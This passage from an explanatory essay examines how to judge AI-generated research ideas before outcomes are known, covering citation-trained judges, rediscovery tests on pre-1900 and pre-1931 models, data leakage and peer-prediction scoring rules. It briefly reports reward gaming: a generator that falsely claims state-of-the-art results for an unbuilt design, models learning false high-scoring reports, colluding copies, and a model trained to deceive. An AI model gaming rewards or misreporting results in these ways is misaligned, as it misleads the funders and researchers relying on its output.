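Ye and colleagues call such tests "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the citation counts, but the counts are only a proxy for an idea's quality. A correct forecast can also be luck. When an AI judge examined records of the models' work on all the benchmark's tasks, it noted luck or guessing in 43% of the runs that ended in a correct answer.

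### Novel papers and short windows

All these tests count citations within a limited period, and novel work tends to need longer to accumulate them. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, call a paper novel if its reference list combines journals that no earlier paper had combined, and they give more weight to harder combinations. They found that citation counts vary more among novel papers than among other papers. Novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited over a short period but much more likely to be in the long run, according to the researchers' summary for LSE, *Bias against novelty in science* (2016).

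Suppose an ordinary paper gets 20 citations a year for three years and then 5 a year, while a novel one gets 5 a year for three years and then 20. The ordinary paper leads by 60 to 15 after three years, the two are level after six, and the novel paper leads by 155 to 95 after ten. A judge trained on three-year counts would learn to score the ordinary paper higher, and a generator trained on that judge would learn to produce ordinary ideas. Papers that are recognized only after decades are extreme cases of the same problem.

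A longer citation window gives slow ideas more time to be recognized, but it makes the training data older. A judge trained in 2026 on ten-year citation counts can use only papers published by 2016, before today's language models existed. Training on two-year counts covers current subjects, but the resulting judge undervalues ideas that are slow to gain citations. Researchers could train one judge on each and compare their ratings. An idea that only the ten-year judge rates highly might be the kind that short windows miss.

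Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers are cited significantly more in other fields, but not in their own. Total citation counts partly reflect this because they include citations from other fields. However, the measure of novelty can miss a radically new theory if the paper cites only the usual journals.

### Learning to look citable

A judge that sees only titles and abstracts may rely on how popular a paper's subject is. Suppose that in half of all pairs, one paper is on a fashionable subject, and that paper gets more citations in 80% of those pairs. A judge that always picks the fashionable paper and guesses on the other pairs is right 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) without assessing the ideas.

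Comparing papers from the same field and year removes the largest differences in citation counts, such as those between mathematics and machine learning, where an average paper gets more citations than a good mathematics paper. It doesn't remove the effect of fashions within a field, so Tong and colleagues also tested pairs with very similar titles and abstracts, and pairs by the same computer scientist from the same three months. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so neither the broad topic nor the author's reputation explains everything the judge learned. It might also have learned to recognise better ideas, or abstracts that report better results.

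Kale and colleagues criticise the earlier study on these grounds, arguing that its judge can respond to a topic's popularity or to how an abstract describes its results. In their own method, the goal is fixed, so the generator can't increase its reward by switching to a popular subject. But each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the reward model was never trained on two published ideas with the same goal but different outcomes. It may have learned mostly which goals attract citations. Researchers could check this by giving it the goals alone and measuring how much its accuracy falls.

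Fixing the goal also doesn't stop a generator from imitating the style of successful papers. One goal was to detect attempts to fool a face recognition system, for instance with a photograph. The untrained generator described a plausible but generic design. After training on the reward, it named its design MAViT and stated that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. Kale and colleagues present this as an example of a more concrete and technically detailed idea, which it is, but the false claim is also what one would expect from a model rewarded for resembling highly cited work. One example can't show how common such claims are.

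As with any reward model, training a generator against the judge magnifies the judge's mistakes. Testing the judge on unseen papers shows that it hasn't merely memorised its training data, but humans wrote those papers without optimising them for the judge's score.

A stronger test would have researchers carry out ideas the generator produced before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the trained generator's ideas had a true win rate of 60%, detecting this with 80% power would take about 194 pairs of ideas. At the roughly $2,800 per idea that Si and colleagues spent, the test would cost just over $1 million, and it would measure only short-run success.

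## Asking models with old knowledge for later theories

Researchers can avoid waiting years to judge a theory by using one whose value is already known. In a *rediscovery test*, they train a language model only on text from before a breakthrough, give it the problem scientists faced at the time, and see whether it arrives at the theory. This is a time split with the cutoff moved back a century or more.

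Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said passing it would be a sign of human-level general intelligence. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and ask it to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) adds that Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade.

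A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907 and had already published it by 1911. A model trained on a complete archive up to 1911 would have seen that idea and would have to find the mathematics to go with it, while a model with a 1906 cutoff would need to find both.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla has tried something similar on a small scale with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters. He first trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text, then on more physics texts. He then taught it to answer questions and rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version of the model, lists the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the light given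 off by hot objects, and radioactive decay. The first two led physicists to quantum theory, in which light carries energy in fixed amounts.

That version scored 0.58 on a set of such problems, and a later version did better. A single score doesn't show whether the model explained some observations fully or all of them partly. Hla also kept the model from the training step where the score peaked, so some of the score is probably luck.

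People who knew the answers also helped the model. A prompt that asks why the old physics fails reveals that the theory is at fault, whereas a physicist in 1900 might have suspected the experiment. The question-answering model underlying the physics models was trained on physics texts from as late as 1904, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. By then Max Planck had proposed that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts. The standard base model's training data also includes some text from after 1900, so Hla trained a cleaner one (Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*). Testing models built on each base with the same problems would show how much the later text helped.

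The rewards used in training may leak even more information about the later theory. Suppose one answer in a hundred happens to describe light as coming in packets, and the scoring rule favours those answers. After enough training, most answers will mention packets, but the information came from whoever wrote the rule.

Scoring the answers is also difficult. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, so a model that writes this may be repeating him rather than anticipating Einstein. Experts can mistakenly reject correct answers. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that physicists who gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished theory problems at first marked several of its right answers wrong because of mistakes in their own solutions.

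### Keeping later knowledge out

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep later text out of a training archive. It presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. A program searched for anachronistic phrases to filter out later documents, but an earlier, smaller version could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list his laws. The full model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

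In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They traced one leak of later text into the training data to library catalogues, which may date a journal by the year it began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore be misdated to before 1913, and TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

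To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues measured how much a description of an event surprises a model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length in bytes

A byte is about one letter. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff date for the historical models, but not for an ordinary modern model. Levine and colleagues had used the same measure for a different purpose, to study how well Talkie predicts the future. On nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*, Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

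Rising surprise shows that a model was trained on little text about later events, but an average over a decade can hide a few leaks. New vocabulary may also raise surprise, regardless of what the model has learned about the events. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model to explain events and give their dates. A strict score required the right year and correct information beyond what the question gave, while a lenient score required only the information.

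| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because these models also fail to recall most earlier events. If TypewriterLM recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events have leaked into its training data (0.6/20.3). The same calculation gives 1.7% for Talkie and 1.5% for GPT-1900. The true shares could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall, or lower, since some answers accepted under lenient grading may be lucky guesses.

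Later physics in the training data would compromise a rediscovery test far more than the names of later presidents would. A single misdated textbook could explain all of relativity, and a quiz on famous events might not reveal the leak. Researchers could search the archive for later technical terms and measure how much probability the model assigns to sentences from later physics papers.

Teaching a model to hold a conversation can reintroduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used one current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla used answers that modern models wrote freely. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting a training answer only if its words came from the historical source passage or from a short list of common words such as "the". Claude Opus still wrote the questions for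 their first 1,000 examples, which people then checked.

### What a failure would mean

If one of these models failed to find relativity, the most likely reason would be that it is weak at science in general. On the harder of two sets of grade-school science questions, GPT-1900's base model got 23.9% right, TypewriterLM 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%. Guessing would give about 25%. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 51.6%. Some of the gap may come from the modern English of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in 1800s prose, GPT-1900 rose from 32% to 36% and the modern model fell from 66% to 54%, which narrowed the gap from 34 points to 18.

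Old archives are also small and badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that scanning software introduces so many errors that a model trained on its output reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Scanning probably garbles equations more than prose. An English archive also leaves out most of the German papers that Einstein read and wrote.

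An experiment with older astronomy shows how little a small model's output can reveal. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested whether training a model with 110 million parameters on Earth-centred astronomy texts could lead it to the idea that the Earth moves. The model sometimes wrote sentences about the Earth's motion, but it never argued for a Sun-centred system. It wrote such sentences more often before this training than after it, so they were probably noise. The paper suggests that the model was too small to sustain an explanation over several sentences.

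A control would help researchers interpret failures. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design but trained on web text. If the twin couldn't explain relativity even after being trained on text about it, we shouldn't expect Talkie to invent it.

Another way around the problem is to test a model on a recent discovery it shouldn't know about yet, as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested in 2025. Researchers can then use the strongest current models and a full archive. But the more recent the discovery, the less certain its importance, so some waiting is still necessary.

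### The argument that models can't leave a framework

Some writers expect even a large model with a perfect archive to fail. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that machine learning makes systems good at predicting within a framework, whereas a scientific revolution replaces the framework. In the nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were more common on low ground, and blamed bad air. Low districts were in fact closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted which districts were in danger without suggesting that the water was to blame.

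In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind makes a more detailed case using general relativity. Following Peirce, he distinguishes *induction*, which finds patterns in data, *deduction*, which derives consequences from assumptions, and *abduction*, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at the first two but can't come up with new axioms. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers attributed its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and might have kept Vulcan as the explanation.

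The cholera example is a weaker argument against language models than against a program given only Farr's tables. A model could also have been trained on the medical literature of the 1850s, which included John Snow's argument that cholera spread through water. Many more doctors blamed the air, so the model's difficulty would have been choosing between ideas already in print.

Zahavy concedes that an AI system might notice that Maxwell's equations for light conflict with Newton's absolute time, which is a reason to look for a new theory even when the data fit the old one. He also thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. The remaining step is choosing those assumptions, and a model might find good ones by trying many combinations of existing ideas and discarding those that lead to contradictions. Observations also guided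 Einstein, who abandoned an earlier version of the theory partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit.

The argument shows that accurate prediction isn't enough for a discovery of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a language model making one. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 physics problems correctly, but they tested known methods, so the result doesn't show whether a language model can make such a discovery.

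### Finding a theory and recognising it

If a model with 1911 knowledge had a 0.5% chance of producing general relativity on each attempt, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%), and a grader with a modern textbook would find the right answers. A physicist in 1911 would have had about five right theories and 995 wrong ones, without a textbook to tell them apart. Even a judge who accepted 90% of the right theories and only 5% of the wrong ones would end up with about 54, of which four or five were right. Researchers can test whether the model can also recognize the right theories by making it rank its own answers before anyone grades them.

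Good results in such a ranking could still come from memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, such as relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the names were disguised. Even with disguised names, it recognised relativity every time because one of the formulas revealed it. On the other four pairs, it was right in 17 of 48 disguised trials.

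Lorentz's theory also shows why fitting the data isn't enough to identify the better theory. He kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. Asimov Press notes that his theory at first explained the known experiments about as well as Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, but Einstein's proved far more fruitful. A test that accepts only the theory that eventually prevailed would fail a model that proposed Lorentz's reasonable alternative, or one that produced Einstein's own 1913 theory of gravity, which he defended for about two years before giving it up.

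Choosing only famous revolutions also rewards a model that proposes new physics for every anomaly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet and found Neptune. They later used the same reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the orbit required a new theory. The model would therefore do well on Mercury but badly on Uranus. A useful test needs both kinds of anomaly. If it contained ten that required a new theory and ninety that didn't, the model would be right about only the ten.

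The tendency to go beyond known facts may produce both discoveries and errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Earlier theoretical work had linked this property of the training data to false statements by models.

No textbook yet exists to check a new theory against. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that it reproduces the known formula for a black hole's entropy, but that reactions were mixed and Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Agreement with known results can't show that such a theory is right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum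 Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have several frameworks for quantum gravity and no experimental evidence for choosing among them.

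## Scoring judgements before the outcome is known

Forecasting tournaments compare each prediction with what happened. Many use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A reader who believes an idea has a 20% chance of working and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Reporting 50% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 0% would raise it to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

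A proper scoring rule requires an outcome, and the outcome of a research idea may be ten years away. Economists have therefore designed rules that score each person's judgements against other people's. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 of these rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for science, policy or business.

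The simplest rule rewards two people when their answers match, which discourages experts from using knowledge that only they have. Lehmann describes a picture-labelling game with this rule. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Likewise, a reviewer who alone knew of a failed trial of the five-language method would score higher by ignoring it.

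### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in *Science* in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each reader says whether an idea is promising and predicts how many of the other readers will say the same. With the two parts weighted equally, a reader who gives answer k scores

log₂(xₖ / yₖ) + Σ xⱼ log₂(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of readers who gave answer k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum covers all possible answers, and pⱼ is the reader's own prediction of xⱼ.

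Suppose 30% of readers call an idea promising and everyone had predicted 15%. "Promising" is then surprisingly common, so readers who chose it get log₂(0.30/0.15) = 1 bit, while those who chose "not promising" get log₂(0.70/0.85), or about −0.28. The second part of the score penalises wrong predictions, and everyone loses about 0.10 for predicting 15%. The totals are 0.90 for readers who answered "promising" and −0.38 for the rest.

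The serum rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose all readers start out believing that either 10% or 50% of them will like an idea, and that the two are equally likely. A reader who likes it then has reason to consider the 50% figure more likely, and expects 43% of readers to like it. A reader who doesn't like it expects only 24%. People who hold an opinion therefore expect others to underestimate how common it is. If everyone else answers honestly, a reader who likes the idea expects to score 0.29 bits on the first part of the score by saying so and −0.28 by denying it. A reader who dislikes it expects 0.05 bits for answering honestly and −0.65 for lying.

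Prelec proved that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what each has privately observed. In other equilibria, people lie and score at least as well, so a group can defeat the scoring by colluding.

The proof doesn't show that the honest answers are true. If 30% of readers sincerely like an idea because its subject is fashionable, they earn their bit whether or not the idea turns out to be valuable. The serum is therefore of limited use for research ideas, where dishonesty probably isn't the main problem. The researchers in TASTE had no obvious reason to lie about the AI safety proposals, yet they agreed hardly more often than they would have by guessing.

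#### Finding the informed minority

Prelec and colleagues later used the same two questions to choose an answer instead of paying people. Their "surprisingly popular" method picks whichever answer is more common than predicted, even if most people reject it. Suppose 60% of readers call an idea promising, but readers predicted, on average, that 80% would. The method picks "not promising", which 40% chose and only 20% were expected to choose. This makes sense if the 40% know of a fatal flaw and know that most readers will miss it.

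Lehmann reports that the method beat majority voting in the original tests, which had known answers. In a later study it did not improve significantly on majority voting, and in three others it did little better than simpler methods. The method works only if some readers know the answer, and it is doubtful that anyone knows which ideas will matter in ten years.

#### What the experiments tested

Most experiments on the truth serum told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it would work equally well with no scoring rule behind it. In one experiment, people who made a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people whose choice was real gave 44%. A third group, who made a hypothetical choice after being told that honesty paid, said they would donate 47%. The assurance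 evidently made people more honest about themselves, but it can't give reviewers any new information about an idea.

The serum gave strange results when applied to forecasts of long-term energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% received high scores, as did those who predicted a rise of 51% or more, but those who predicted a rise between these ranges received negative scores. No actual price could make the middle forecast worse than both of its neighbours. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the serum's assumptions did not hold.

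They probably wouldn't hold for AI-generated ideas either. Readers need to start from the same beliefs, but different expectations caused some of the disagreements in TASTE. The serum also needs many readers per idea. A prediction that one reader in 16 will like a proposal can't be scored precisely with fewer than 16 readers, and at 16 readers each, 1,000 proposals would require 16,000 readings. Later versions work with two or three readers, though some allow only yes-or-no answers.

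### Paying reviewers to read carefully

Scoring rules may still help by making reviewers work harder. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from the right box as evidence. Those who would be paid according to the truth did the most extra tasks, those who bet on one another's answers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. People who made more effort also guessed better. More effort might also have prevented the misreadings behind some of the disagreements in TASTE.

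*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) describes a rule for scoring conference reviewers before a paper's impact is known. Each reviewer scores a paper, predicts a second reviewer's score, sees a third reviewer's score, and updates the prediction. Reviewers earn credits for accurate predictions and for giving scores that help others predict, and they can use the credits to have their own papers reviewed. Srinivasan and Morgenstern stress that reviewers predict one another's scores and not the paper's impact, so the rule rewards careful reading only to the extent that careful readers give similar scores.

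Rules like this can also reward false reports. In the first experiment on a simple version of peer prediction, people played the same game repeatedly and quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than truthful ones. People paid a flat fee reported more truthfully. The game made cheating unusually easy and honesty took no effort, so the result may not apply to reviewers reading long proposals. It is more worrying for AI judges, because training gives a model many thousands of chances to learn which reports score highest, whether or not they are true.

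### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal scoring* divides forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and scores each forecaster by how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in an earlier tournament. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows each group's median error, scaled so that the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better.

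| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People trying to match the superforecasters did about as well on the central forecast as people trying to match reality, and slightly worse on the full range. Both groups beat the control group. But the superforecasters had proved themselves on questions with known answers and were competing to predict actual outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record of picking research ideas that paid off ten years later, so readers of AI proposals would have no such panel to match.

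In a second study, two teams of forecasters with strong records estimated in August 2020 how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. Nobody could ever observe the answers, because that would require seeing deaths both with and without each policy. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

However, the teams' forecasts of total deaths without any new policy can be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which measures work best, so the rankings could still be right, but the teams' agreement on them doesn't show that they are.

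Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, usually by a small amount. One reason to do so is knowing something that the other team probably doesn't. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But each person might have only a 0.1% chance of finding an obscure fact about a specialised proposal, and then the whole team would miss it 95% of the time.

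Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using the method to judge how insightful an explanation is or how much a question would reveal. Both are close to judgements of research taste, but the method still needs to be tested on them.

### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that needs no event. Participants state a probability one after another, each seeing all the earlier statements. After every statement, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last statement stands in for the truth. A participant who moves the forecast from q to q′ earns

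r log₂(q′ / q) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q′) / (1 − q))

where r is the final forecast. Say the question is whether an idea will prove worth pursuing, and a participant moves the forecast from 20% to 30%. If the market closes at 40%, the participant earns 0.4 × 0.585 − 0.6 × 0.193 = 0.12 bits. If it closes at 10%, the participant loses about 0.11. The last few participants get a flat fee, so that nobody is paid according to a forecast they could easily sway. If everyone simply repeats the first number, nobody earns anything.

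Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if participants start from the same beliefs and their evidence is independent given the truth. The last participant then knows everything the earlier ones knew, so the final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. They report no experiments but call for some.

Lehmann describes two experiments on similar markets. In one, participants saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share of black ones. Markets that settled on their own closing price were as accurate as markets that settled on the true share, but many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have known which kind of market they were in. In the other experiment, which had only 78 participants, the self-settling markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

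The urn experiment also gave every participant a separate draw of real evidence, whereas readers of a research proposal all see the same few pages and have often read the same earlier papers. The twentieth reader may add nothing to what the first five said, and the closing price, however precise, will then reflect only the field's current opinion.

### The surrogate index

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the *surrogate index*, a way to estimate the long-term effects of a treatment or policy without a panel of judges. Analysts use past cases to learn how early signals predict the late outcome, then apply that relationship to new cases where only the signals are known.

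Suppose a funder knows what its old projects were worth after ten years. It groups them by two signals from the first two years: whether a trial succeeded and whether another laboratory took up the idea.

| Early signals | Average value of old projects | Share of new human ideas | Share of new AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 70% | 60% |
| Successful trial only | 4 | 10% | 20% |
| Uptake only | 6 | 15% | 10% |
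| Both | 20 | 5% | 10% |

The index for the human ideas is 0.70 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.0. The same calculation gives 4.0 for the AI ideas, so the funder would prefer them eight years before the real values are known.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The comparison between groups must be fair, as it is under random assignment. The method also requires *surrogacy* and *comparability*. Surrogacy means that once we know the early signals, knowing a case's group doesn't help us predict the outcome. Comparability means that the signals predict the outcome in new cases the same way they did in old ones.

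Surrogacy fails if an idea creates value in a way the signals don't capture. Zachary's study of a small social group would have had poor signals for decades, because its value came from a use nobody had thought of. Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the signals and the outcome. A strong laboratory may get both successful trials and valuable results because its staff are skilled. Giving a weak idea an easier trial would then improve the signal without changing the idea's value. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes leads to overestimates. A change can even improve the early signals while making the long-term outcome worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

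Comparability is the harder assumption to defend for AI-generated ideas. In the funder's old projects, a successful trial was a good sign partly because nobody had designed the ideas to pass one. Suppose a developer has trained a model to produce ideas that succeed in trials, and it has learned to propose ones that pass easily but matter little. Its ideas with only a successful trial might be worth 1 on average instead of 4, and those with both signals 8 instead of 20. The true average across all its ideas would then be 2.2, below the human ideas' 3.0, but the index would still be 4.0.

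In Si and colleagues' trials, an index based on readers' ratings would have been misleading in a similar way. Higher-rated human ideas tended to get slightly better results, but the AI ideas did no better than the human ones despite their higher ratings.

#### Evidence from companies

Companies have tested the surrogate index more thoroughly than research funders have, because they run many experiments and see the outcomes within months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 Netflix experiments that gave different groups of users different versions of the service, and tested whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But the index detected only 79% by one count, and 65% by another, of the changes that were clear improvements in the 63-day data.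 If most changes make no clear difference, two methods can agree most of the time because both find nothing, so the lower figures are a better measure of how well the index finds rare successes.

A good index can also be better than choosing whatever looks best early on. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against a company's revenue after 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the actual effect. But choosing which customers to target by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

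Many firms use a cruder version, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls the "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. An example would be multiplying a paper's two-year citations by five to predict its ten-year total, which would undervalue novel papers that start slowly.

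Netflix could compare results at 14 days with results at 63 days because both periods had passed and the service had changed little in between. A research funder that wants to predict value after ten years has only human ideas to learn from. It could build an index from AI ideas if it settled for predicting results after a year, but a newer model trained to produce good early signals might make that index unreliable too.

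### When the judges are copies

A funder with thousands of proposals may want to fill the panel with AI judges. If they share a mistake, however, adding more of them doesn't correct it. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 judges are worth about nine independent ones, and with 0.5 they are worth about two. A majority vote can't help 25 copies of one model that always give the same answer: if each is right 62% of the time, so is the majority, whereas 25 independent readers would reach 89%.

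Copies of a model also distort each of the scoring rules. Suppose a truth-serum panel has 20 people and 80 copies of a model, and everyone predicts that 40% will call an idea promising. All the copies and five of the people call it promising, for a total of 85%. Each "promising" answer earns 1.1 bits from the first part of the score, and the 15 people who honestly disagree lose 2 bits each. In reciprocal scoring, two teams of copies would agree almost perfectly without doing any research. In a self-resolving market, suppose one piece of evidence should double the odds, raising the forecast from 20% to 33%. If five copies each treat it as their own discovery, they will double the odds five times and push the forecast to 89%.

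Judges based on different models may not be independent, since developers train the models on much of the same text. Chen and colleagues found that different models tend to propose similar ideas, so they may also prefer the same ones. A funder can measure how often two judges are wrong together by testing them on pairs of ideas that have already been tried. If each judge picks the better idea 64% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 13% of pairs. If both are wrong on 30%, the second judge adds little.

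#### Tests with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a form of peer prediction on language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the change in log probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 40%, it scores log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes.

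The researchers trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using four copies of the model and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring used no correct answers, and worked better than using a model with 7 billion parameters as an ordinary judge. In other tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

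So copies of one model can provide useful scores, at least on these questions, which covered 85 subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. The questions had known answers, and Llama had presumably learned many of those answers before the researchers trained it to deceive. Honest copies could therefore predict one another because they shared correct knowledge. When asked whether a research direction will matter in ten years, the copies may share only a guess, and the method would reward that guess in the same way. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to models with different beliefs if the pool is large and diverse, but they leave collusion among the models as an open problem.

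*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth-serum score as a reward in training a language model, to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper's theory assumes that respondents' private signals are independent given the overall distribution of answers. Repeated answers from one model can satisfy this assumption, but the distribution then reflects only that model's habits. Applying a truth serum to these answers could make the model report its opinion of an idea more faithfully, which is useful when it would otherwise flatter the person who proposed the idea, but it adds no one else's opinion.

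### Testing a few ideas at random

A funder can reward honest forecasts without waiting for every outcome. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if each forecast has only some chance of being checked. The funder could ask judges for the probability that each of 100 ideas will succeed in a trial, then try five chosen at random and pay the judges by their Brier scores on those. Since the judges don't know which five the funder will try, they have reason to be honest about all 100. Multiplying the payments by 20 would keep the expected reward for each forecast the same as if the funder tried them all.

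Si and colleagues spent roughly $2,800 per idea, so five trials at that rate would cost about $14,000. Five trials would provide little evidence about which judge is best, but the results would accumulate across rounds and could reveal errors that all the judges share. Comparing the judges with one another can't reveal those errors. The funder would still learn only about short-run success.

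## Judging arguments when no experiment can decide

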